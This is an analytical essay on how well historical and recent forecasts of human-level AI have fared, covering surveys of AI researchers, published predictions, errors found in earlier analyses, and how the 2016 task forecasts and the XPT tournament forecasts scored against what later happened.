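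The wording of Dreyfus's report makes it easy to misread. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often says something is impossible for a "digital computer" when he means a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Such claims have proved wrong about computers in general, in chess and much else, but Muehlhauser thinks they were largely correct about 1960s methods, and for roughly the right reasons. He guesses that he would have sided with the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject in the 1960s, and with the sceptics if he had spent more than 40. He admits that he made this guess with hindsight.

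The best evidence about what ordinary researchers expected is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. The AI researcher Donald Michie published the results in 1973. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* dates the poll to 1972 and says it is unclear whether Michie ran it himself. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the number of people who chose each answer when asked about human-level AI:

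| Time until human-level AI | People | Share | Year, counting from 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% | 1977 |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% | 1982 |
| 20 years | 16 | 25% | 1992 |
| 50 years | 20 | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | 41% | After 2022 |

The median answer was 50 years. Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that almost every survey since then had a shorter median, usually 30 to 40 years. The options were coarse, so someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to pick either 20 or 50. When Grace wrote, almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong. The 50 years ended in 2022, and the largest group, the 26 people who said "more than 50 years", was right. Theirs was the safest answer, but the survey results suggest that the field was not full of people promising intelligent machines within twenty years.

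Grace compares these 63 answers with a database of published predictions, which contains only eleven others from before 1980. Most of what people now remember as early AI researchers' opinion comes from those eleven.

Muehlhauser reached a similar view by reading histories of the field and looking up the original predictions. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 and finds that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timeline. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. Researchers on a 1984 panel introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn one another about inflated expectations. For 1971 to 1992, the database contains only three published individual predictions of anything like HLMI.

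Researchers may also have had reasons to sound unsure. In 1972 ten of them, including Michie and McCarthy, met at Lake Como to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. Powell (2023) argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was "too early" to speculate, since they were already predicting risks while putting off action to reduce them. Michie's respondents were answering a poll, so they had less reason to choose their words for an audience.

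### Predictions from computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of the three predictions from 1971 to 1992, and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computer hardware to see when it would reach that level. In a 1998 paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec put the requirement at about 100 trillion instructions per second and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. His hardware forecast looks about right. A graphics card that sold for $1,599 in 2022 could do around 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, although these are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions.

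Enough hardware does not guarantee human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) describe many forecasts as "Moore's law hence AI", because they infer AI from the doubling of transistors on a chip every couple of years. They distinguish between grind, which is progress through steady work and money, and insight, which needs new ideas. People can predict grind fairly well, but few mathematicians would give a date for the proof of a famous conjecture, because it depends on insight. A hardware forecast therefore depends on an argument that no further insight is necessary, which Armstrong and Sotala found was often missing.

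Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. He added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The thirty years ended in 2023, but his range runs until 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has the longest list of dated predictions. Armstrong and Sotala quote his central one, that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", which he calls consistent. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also describes the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail, and people can now check those descriptions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the book as one of five case studies, alongside Dreyfus's critique.

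Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127 out of 147, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong then organised an independent check on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He divided the predictions into 172 statements, which volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. In 2013 he reported that the results were split roughly evenly between right and wrong. One clearly wrong prediction was that people would create most text by speaking to a computer.

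Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, and published the results in 2020. More than half of the ratings were plainly "false". For example, Kurzweil had expected keyboards to be rare by then.

These audits are better evidence than Karpathy's grades for Hacker News comments, because Kurzweil gave years for his predictions and Armstrong listed the statements before anyone rated them. Like those grades, though, the audits have no baseline, and Kurzweil didn't give probabilities. Many of the statements are about consumer products, and someone who was too early about keyboards may not be too early about human-level AI. But the gap between 86% and about half shows that the score depends heavily on who grades the predictions.

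### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

People often joke that AI is always twenty years away. The famous predictions do look a little like that:

| Predictor and year | Date predicted | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| Simon, 1960 | 1980 | 20 |
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| Good, 1965 | By the end of 2000 | Up to 35 |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation | About 25 to 30 |
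| Good, 1970 | 1994 (range 1984 to 2004) | 24 |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| Moravec, 1998 | The 2020s (hardware only) | 22 to 31 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | 30 |

Four of the nine rows are predictions by Good, though, and people remember these predictions because they were bold. Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke on a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had assembled the collection from the literature.

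Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down. If it gave a 50% date, he used that. If it covered a group of experts, he used the median expert's date, so a survey could become one entry. These rules turn Vinge's range into 2017, 24 years after he made the prediction, although he didn't single out that year.

The predictions did cluster around twenty years ahead, which was the most common gap. Of the 95, 34 (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, but almost two thirds fell outside that range. Predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven were for dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala call the peak among supposed experts "weak evidence" of a preference for the 16-to-25-year range.

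### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the 33 they counted as non-expert. The graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, and they concluded that there was no sign that experts added anything.

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that this comparison was a mistake. The public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert, but it did have one for how they had arrived at the prediction, with eight options such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". There were 62 rows marked "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts. Sotala thought that these rows must have been mistaken for the experts' predictions, and he and Armstrong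 agreed that the finding came from an error.

"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert gave a date without further justification, or that a non-expert relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated researchers' opinions counted as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, was classified as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, known for his mathematical theory of AI, was classified as a non-expert.

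Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Grace estimates that these repeated entries make up a little over 10% of the data. Most of the other labels probably matched people's expertise, and only about ten were obviously doubtful, but she considers the grouping too muddled to show much about experts. This database therefore doesn't support the claim that experts and non-experts are indistinguishable. The claim could still be true, since nobody had yet compared them properly.

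The 36% figure still holds because it doesn't depend on the faulty column. The broader criticism that the forecasts contradict one another also holds, since two predictions fifty years apart can't both be close to the true date.

Armstrong then regrouped an edited version of the data by the kind of person who made each prediction. Here "AGI researchers" are people who worked specifically on general intelligence, and "AI researchers" are the rest of the field.

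| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, and their predictions were more like those of futurists than those of their colleagues. This could be because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose it as their research topic, or because working on it makes people optimistic.

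Armstrong warned that the data was "incredibly sparse". The groups may have contained only 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, since those sizes reproduce all ten percentages exactly. If so, the 13% for "others" would be one person, and a second would have doubled it. The difference between AGI researchers and AI researchers would be 7 out of 13 against 6 out of 22, which could easily be partly luck.

### Why predictions might cluster

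Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed one explanation in 2007 and named it the Maes-Garreau law, after two people whose remarks had suggested it. The law holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Kurzweil's prediction of 2029, the year he turns 81, is an obvious example. Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

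If the predicted dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the predictor's expected death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen within five years of that death by chance. That leaves little for the law to explain. The looser claim that people prefer dates within their own lifetime would need a different test.

Selection probably matters more. Grace notes that public statements about AI tend to be more optimistic than survey answers, and the effect could be large. In the Michie poll, only 17 of 63 respondents expected human-level AI within twenty years. Suppose, for illustration, that half of those 17 had published their predictions, along with one in twenty of the other 46. About nine of the eleven or so published predictions would then have been for within twenty years. Someone who read only those would have thought that a large majority of the field expected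 human-level AI that soon, when about three quarters of the respondents did not.

The people who collected the predictions also affected which ones were included. The cleaned database contained 65 individual forecasts, which Muehlhauser sorted by origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a tight-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. That leaves 19 others (Muehlhauser's page says 29, but that would make the total 75). MIRI had hired the collectors, and it had close ties to both the futurists and the site that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that people with connections in machine learning would have found a fairly different set.

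The futurists may also have influenced one another. They discussed the same topics on the same mailing lists, and anyone who extrapolated the same hardware trend would have arrived at a similar date. Eighteen such predictions are much weaker evidence than eighteen independent ones. The database doesn't record who had read whom, so it can't show how much they copied one another.

More than a third of the 65 forecasts come from 2011 and 2012, which makes it hard to test the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. A cluster at twenty years in interviews from those years is also a cluster around 2031, so it could reflect agreement on a date rather than a habit of saying twenty years. Checking whether people always say twenty years takes many forecasts from every decade, and there are very few from the 1970s and 1980s. Michie's respondents are the main group from that period, and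 contrary to the joke, they mostly said fifty years or more.

### A constant yearly chance

There is also an innocent way for a forecast to stay twenty years away. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI depends on a discovery that is equally likely to come in any year, as long as it hasn't come already. If the yearly chance is $h$, the chance of getting through twenty years without it is $(1-h)^{20}$. For her median to be twenty years away, this has to equal one half:

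$$(1-h)^{20} = 0.5, \qquad h = 1 - 0.5^{1/20} \approx 0.034 .$$

If a forecaster thinks human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't arrived already, then a median of twenty years implies a chance of about 3.4% a year. If she gives that median in 1960 and human-level AI hasn't arrived by 1980, the yearly chance is still 3.4% and her median is now 2000. In 2000 it is 2020. She has said "twenty years" three times without contradicting herself or ignoring any evidence. Her probability of arrival by a fixed date does fall, as it should. For arrival by 2000, it falls from 75% in 1960 to 50% in 1980.

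By 2020 she has waited sixty years, or three periods of twenty, and each of them had a 50% chance of passing without an arrival. The chance of all three doing so is

$$0.5^3 = \frac{1}{8} = 12.5\% .$$

This is as likely as getting three heads in a row, so it counts only slightly against her view. Someone whose median had always been five years away would have been through twelve such periods, which has a 1 in 4,096 chance.

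Her median stays at twenty years only if she is sure of the 3.4% annual chance, which is hard to justify for an event that has never happened. Suppose that in 1960 she had instead given equal weight to a twenty-year and a hundred-year median. Her combined median would have been about 41 years. Sixty years without an arrival are about five times as likely on the slower view (66% against 12.5%), so by 2020 she should give that view 84%. Her median would then be about 78 years away. A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should therefore move her median further away as the years pass, unless progress in AI gives her a reason not to. People forecasting today have seen much more of that progress, so this example doesn't settle what they should predict.

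Few of the famous predictors seem to have assumed that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving every year. Moravec and Kurzweil relied on hardware trends, which point to a particular period and make arrival more likely as it approaches. With a forecast of that kind, the predicted date gets closer every year. Kurzweil's 1999 book gave a date of 2029, which was thirty years away then and is three years away in 2026.

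## Surveys of AI researchers and the milestones that can now be checked

A survey can include researchers who would never have published a prediction unprompted, and the surveyors can ask the same question again a few years later. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and released the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The surveys attract a lot of attention. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

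### Who answered

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four more. For the 2024 survey it emailed 19,874 addresses, as the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580, after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

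| Fielded | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, one year earlier than Grace and colleagues do. The table leaves out a 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues because they reworded or altered many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains.

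Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 didn't respond. This would bias the results if researchers who expect HLMI soon are more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But this check only works for characteristics known for everyone invited, and the surveyors don't know the timelines of people who didn't respond.

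The sample also probably has too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey make this point themselves and say that these companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If the companies' staff expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the survey's dates are later than those of the field as a whole.

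The newest answers, given in December 2024, were also 21 months old when AI Impacts released them. Before that release, in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still had to use 2047 as the most recent forecast from a large expert survey.

### From many answers to one date

The dates in the table come from averaged curves, so they can differ from the typical researcher's answer. For example, people quote two different dates as the result of the 2016 survey. Among respondents who named a year for each probability, the median answer to the HLMI question was 40 years, or 2056. The averaged curve, which also includes respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, reached 50% after 45 years, in 2061.

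For full automation of labour, AI Impacts lists a median answer of 90 years, a table in the supplement to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives 100, and the averaged curve gives about 120. The 100 may be a mistake, since the table's whole row (50, 100 and 200 years) matches what AI Impacts lists for a related question, about an occupation that respondents expected to be among the last to be automated.

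An averaged forecast also doesn't show how much individual researchers disagree. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. That average could result from every researcher giving it a 10% chance, or from one in ten being certain it would arrive by then and the other nine being certain it would take longer. The actual answers were somewhere between these extremes, and individuals did disagree a lot. In the 2016 survey, the averaged curve reached 50% after 30 years for respondents who had studied in Asia and after 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Respondents seem to have been unaware of how much their field disagreed, since more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI.

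In a 2024 report, Tom Adamczewski reworked the 2023 data with several changes to the analysis. AI Impacts announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that his code was open for others to use, so anyone can now test how much the headline date depends on such choices.

### Asking about tasks and asking about jobs

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI, but researchers in all four surveys put it more than fifty years later. The gap was 69 years in 2023 (2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation) and 56 years in 2024.

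The two questions went to different people, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the groups were random halves of the same population, with hundreds of people in each, so chance can't explain repeated gaps of decades. The difference must come from how AI Impacts asked. It asked the HLMI group about HLMI directly. The other group first estimated when machines would be able to do four particular jobs, then named an occupation they expected to be automated very late and estimated when that would happen, and only then estimated when all occupations would be automated.

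The 2016 medians show how far apart the answers were:

| What machines would be able to do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon's job | 30 | 20% |
| HLMI (every task) | 40 | 10% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 1% |
| Full automation of labour | 90 | 0.01% |

Researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task, ten years before they expected machines to be able to do AI research, which is one of those tasks. They also judged HLMI a thousand times as likely as full automation of labor within the next 20 years.

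Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey still don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the wording both contribute. A plausible guess is that people who have just thought of an occupation that would be very hard to automate have an obstacle in mind that doesn't occur to people who have only read the phrase "every task". If so, the later dates come from people who had thought about the question for longer. But focusing on one job that is hard to automate could equally make people too pessimistic. The surveys don't show which date is closer to what researchers believe, or whether most of them had a settled belief before AI Impacts asked.

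### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

A smaller effect appears even when the event is the same. In 2016, half of the HLMI group gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the median was 40 years away. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and their median was 30%. (AI Impacts had meant to ask about 50 years, but a typo made the two halves directly comparable.) AI Impacts found the same tendency among members of the public it had recruited online to test the questions.

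Question wording also affected the same survey's forecasts for narrow tasks. AI Impacts described 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and asked each researcher about four chosen at random. Researchers asked when there would be a 90% chance that a robot could fold laundry as well as a shop worker gave a median of 10 years, while those asked for the probability within ten years gave only 55%. For composing a song good enough to reach the US top 40, the chance within ten years was 50% under one wording and 27.5% under the other.

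The people who gave probabilities were more pessimistic about the ten-year mark than those who named years on 22 of the 32 tasks in AI Impacts' two lists of medians, equally optimistic on five and more optimistic on four. (The lists don't show which group was more optimistic about the Putnam mathematics competition.) If we draw a straight line between each pair of stated points, the people who named years expected about 18 of the 32 tasks to be feasible after ten years, and those who gave probabilities expected about 13. With 352 respondents, each median comes from about 22 people at most, so a difference on any single task could easily be noise, but the overall direction is hard to explain as noise.

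Two people on Hacker News can therefore both be quoting the same survey correctly when one cites "2047, according to AI researchers" and the other replies "no, 2116". When surveys are worded differently, differences in their results are weak evidence about whether opinion has changed. Comparisons within either column of the table of surveys are safer because the wording stayed almost the same.

### Scoring the 32 tasks in 2023

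Only the 2016 survey's forecasts for narrow tasks can be scored so far. Levermore (2023) scored them in a post for AI Impacts. He used only the answers from people who had named years, because the other half had been asked about fixed periods, the shortest of which, ten years, had not yet ended. A task counted as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, so he compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023, 6.5 years after it.

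He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been done and thought the right number was probably between 7 and 15. The researchers' median forecasts implied about 9. The ten included playing poker, transcribing speech in a noisy room and writing simple Python programs.

The total could have been right even if the individual forecasts were poor, so Levermore also calculated a Brier score. This required a probability at 5.5 years, but the survey had only asked when the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, so he rounded down. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance after 5 years and 50% after 10, he used 10% for 5.5 years. The forecasts scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% (lower is better).

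Levermore thought his rounding was unfair to the researchers, but a fairer rule, which draws straight lines between the stated points, hardly changes the score, at 0.22. The rounding recorded six of the ten completed tasks as 10% forecasts. Each of the six adds a penalty of 0.81, and together they make up about 70% of the total penalty. The straight lines raise the probabilities of tasks that labs had completed, but also of tasks they hadn't. For example, the probability for playing new levels of *Angry Birds* better than the best humans rises from 50% to 80%, and Levermore judged that no program had done it.

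The rounding matters more for his other comparisons. He asked what would have happened if the researchers had put every date 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer, or if their forecasts had been shuffled between tasks. The right-hand column repeats these comparisons with straight lines, and the last row adds a forecaster who gives every task the same chance.

| Forecasts | Levermore's score | Score with straight lines |
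|---|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| All dates 1.5 times later | 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) | 0.23 |
| All dates 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled between tasks | 0.31 (one random shuffle) | 0.27 (average over all shuffles) |
| 25% for every task | not calculated | 0.22 |

Levermore concluded that the researchers had been fairly accurate, and that readers should lean slightly towards their forecasts for tasks not yet done. The researchers' own dates still score better than the shifted ones, but their margin over the later dates shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01. A different verdict on one or two of the 32 tasks could reverse so small a lead.

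The last row shows that someone who knew nothing about AI could have scored as well as the researchers by giving every milestone a 25% chance. That person would have needed a decent guess at the overall pace of progress, but any figure from about 20% to 40% would have worked. The researchers did know something about which tasks would come first, because shuffling their forecasts among the tasks made their score worse. But they lost that advantage through confident forecasts that turned out to be wrong, mostly about games.

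All of this depends on Levermore's verdicts, which he calls somewhat subjective. The short names in his table can make the tasks look easier than they were. For example, the task he lists as writing good Python code required a system to write a readable sorting program from only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. He judged that systems could do this but couldn't yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks and get past plagiarism detectors. Another judge could reasonably disagree with either verdict.

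### Which kinds of task came early

Levermore's impression was that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Sorting his 32 verdicts into five groups supports this. The expected numbers again use straight lines between the stated points. The grouping is rough, since explaining a computer's moves in a game could go under games instead of language.

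| Kind of task | Tasks | Expected by early 2023 | Judged done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and code | 11 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Images, speech and music | 7 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Mathematics and algorithms | 4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |

The totals, 9 milestones expected and 10 met, were therefore close because researchers were too cautious about language and too hopeful about games, and these errors roughly cancelled out.

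The result for games may reflect what labs wanted to do more than what they could do. Levermore could only count public successes, and a lab gains little from beating people at *Angry Birds*. A task that nobody attempts still counts as a failed forecast. This explanation is weaker for robotics, because a machine that folded clothes as fast as a shop worker would be worth a great deal of money.

### Ten years after the survey

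The ten-year forecasts reached their end date in mid-2026. Respondents who gave their forecasts as years had given 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by then. The four exceptions were translating a newly discovered language from a single parallel text (20 years), writing a bestseller (30), matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition (35), and routinely proving new theorems good enough for top mathematics journals (50).

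A full scoring at this point would extend Levermore's and could also test the two wordings against each other, because the respondents who gave probabilities gave them for exactly ten years ahead. They expected about 13 tasks to be done by then, while respondents who saw the other wording expected about 18. Ten tasks were done by early 2023, so three more would match the lower figure. Many of the remaining tasks need the sort of careful judgement that Levermore made in his appendix, but a few are easier to score.

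The Putnam competition is the clearest case, and the forecast was far too late. The survey's median forecast was that AI would take 35 years to perform as well as the best human entrants, but it took less than ten. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 papers, where the best human entrant had scored 90. The model worked on the problems after the contest, with a lot of computing power, and the score is the company's own, but it is well above what the survey required. Respondents who gave probabilities had put the chance of this happening within ten years at 5%.

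One success at 5% doesn't by itself show that the forecasts were bad. Three of the 32 tasks were given a chance of 5% or less of happening within ten years, and if those chances were right and independent, there was about an 11% chance that at least one would happen. But later forecasts about mathematics may have been too cautious as well. In October 2023, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by 2050, according to VentureBeat. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented a solution to one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Mathematicians working independently also claim credit, and they too relied on advanced models. This is a strong hint that the forecast was too cautious, but it can't be resolved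 until other mathematicians have accepted a proof and worked out how much of it the AI did. If the result holds up, the median forecast was about 24 years too late.

Researchers had already shortened their forecasts for mathematics by then. Their median forecast for when AI would prove theorems publishable in top journals moved from 2066 (50 years away) in the 2016 survey to 2045 (22 years away) in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts may have calculated the two figures differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 21-year change.

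Folding laundry, by contrast, has taken longer than researchers predicted. Their median forecast was 5.5 years, which meant a 50% chance by about the end of 2021, but Levermore judged in 2023 that no robot could do it. Companies have since shown robots folding clothes. In August 2025, for example, the robotics company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot folding towels. Such videos don't establish that a robot meets the survey's standard, which was to match the quality and speed of the median clothing-store employee.

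These errors cancelled out in Levermore's total, but they don't for HLMI. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever kind of task takes longest. Software that wins the Putnam 25 years earlier than forecast doesn't bring HLMI forward by 25 years if robots still can't stack shelves or fit pipes. AI that is good at mathematics and code might bring HLMI forward indirectly by speeding up research on robots, but the 2016 forecasts contain no test of that.

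The 2023 survey includes its own short-term forecasts, which will be easier to use because they come due soon. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave each of three milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028: AI building a payment-processing website from scratch, AI downloading and fine-tuning a language model by itself, and AI producing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician. The first two are coding tasks, the kind on which the 2016 respondents had been too cautious.

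## Forecasting tournaments, and how experts compare with the public

AI researchers who take a survey answer it once and gain nothing by being right. A forecasting tournament rewards accuracy and gives people weeks or months to change their minds. Its questions cover the next few years as well as the distant future, so some predictions can be checked early enough to show who forecasts well. Tournaments also recruit superforecasters, who may know little about AI but have good forecasting records on other subjects.

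### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The tournament had 172 questions. Participants answered alone at first and later in teams, and each team wrote up its main arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy, and also arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. (They hoped to see whether argument would bring the two groups together, which it mostly didn't.)

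The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the answers of other skilled forecasters. The idea is that guessing what a group of careful people will conclude requires careful thought. The method does not protect against a mistake that the whole group shares.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports two of the questions about human-level AI. One asked when a single system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The other asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of a well-known book on superintelligent machines, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

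| Median forecast, October 2022 | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the four-test system | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 | 2029 to 2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts gave a date for the four-test system, and only five answered the question about Bostrom. The superforecasters' date was also far later than the one on Metaculus. On the day the tournament closed, the median for Metaculus' harder AGI question was 2040, even though its tests are stricter than the tournament's.

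*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* contains a possible reason for the late dates. It compares the tournament's forecasts with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's figures for the yearly growth in spending on training ranged from 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters' ranged from 6% to 11% and the experts' from 6% to 20%. From 2022 to 2030, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 2.3, growth of 34% by about 10, and growth of 91% by about 180. Someone who expects labs to little more than double their spending will naturally expect slower progress than someone who expects a tenfold increase.

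After the tournament, the organisers surveyed the participants again, this time without rewards or teams, and some of the answers contradict each other. They asked for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output was more than 15% above any earlier year's, and the median AI expert said 15%. They also asked, without mentioning AI, for the chance of such a year by 2100, and the median AI expert said 5%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second number should be at least as high as the first. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100.

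The difference between the two questions is that one uses the term "transformative AI". As with HLMI and full automation of labour in the AI Impacts surveys, the label seems to have influenced the answers more than the event it described. The participants had just spent four months on such questions, so practice at forecasting doesn't eliminate this effect.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been answered by events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had put on what happened. On four questions about AI, the answer was very little:

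| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
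| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The olympiad question is the simplest to score. The Brier scores for superforecasters and domain experts are

$$(0.023-1)^2 \approx 0.955 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.086-1)^2 \approx 0.835 .$$

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups did badly, though the experts did somewhat less badly. They had given the event 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had, so its occurrence shifts the odds between the two views by a factor of 3.7 in the experts' favour. If no system had reached gold standard by then, both groups would have scored below 0.01, and the superforecasters' tiny lead would have attracted no attention.

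The four surprises probably share a cause. Language models improved faster than the participants expected, which raised scores on all four tests. The surprises are therefore weaker evidence about who understands AI than four unrelated events would be.

The experts were also not better forecasters in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Their better result on AI could therefore be partly due to a general tendency to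 expect fast progress in one's own field.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough that it could easily be luck. One standard deviation is a typical difference between a participant and the average.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The trend rule is more relevant to AI, because predicting no change works well for whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon this year but badly for an AI benchmark score. A forecaster who departs from a trend should be able to explain why.

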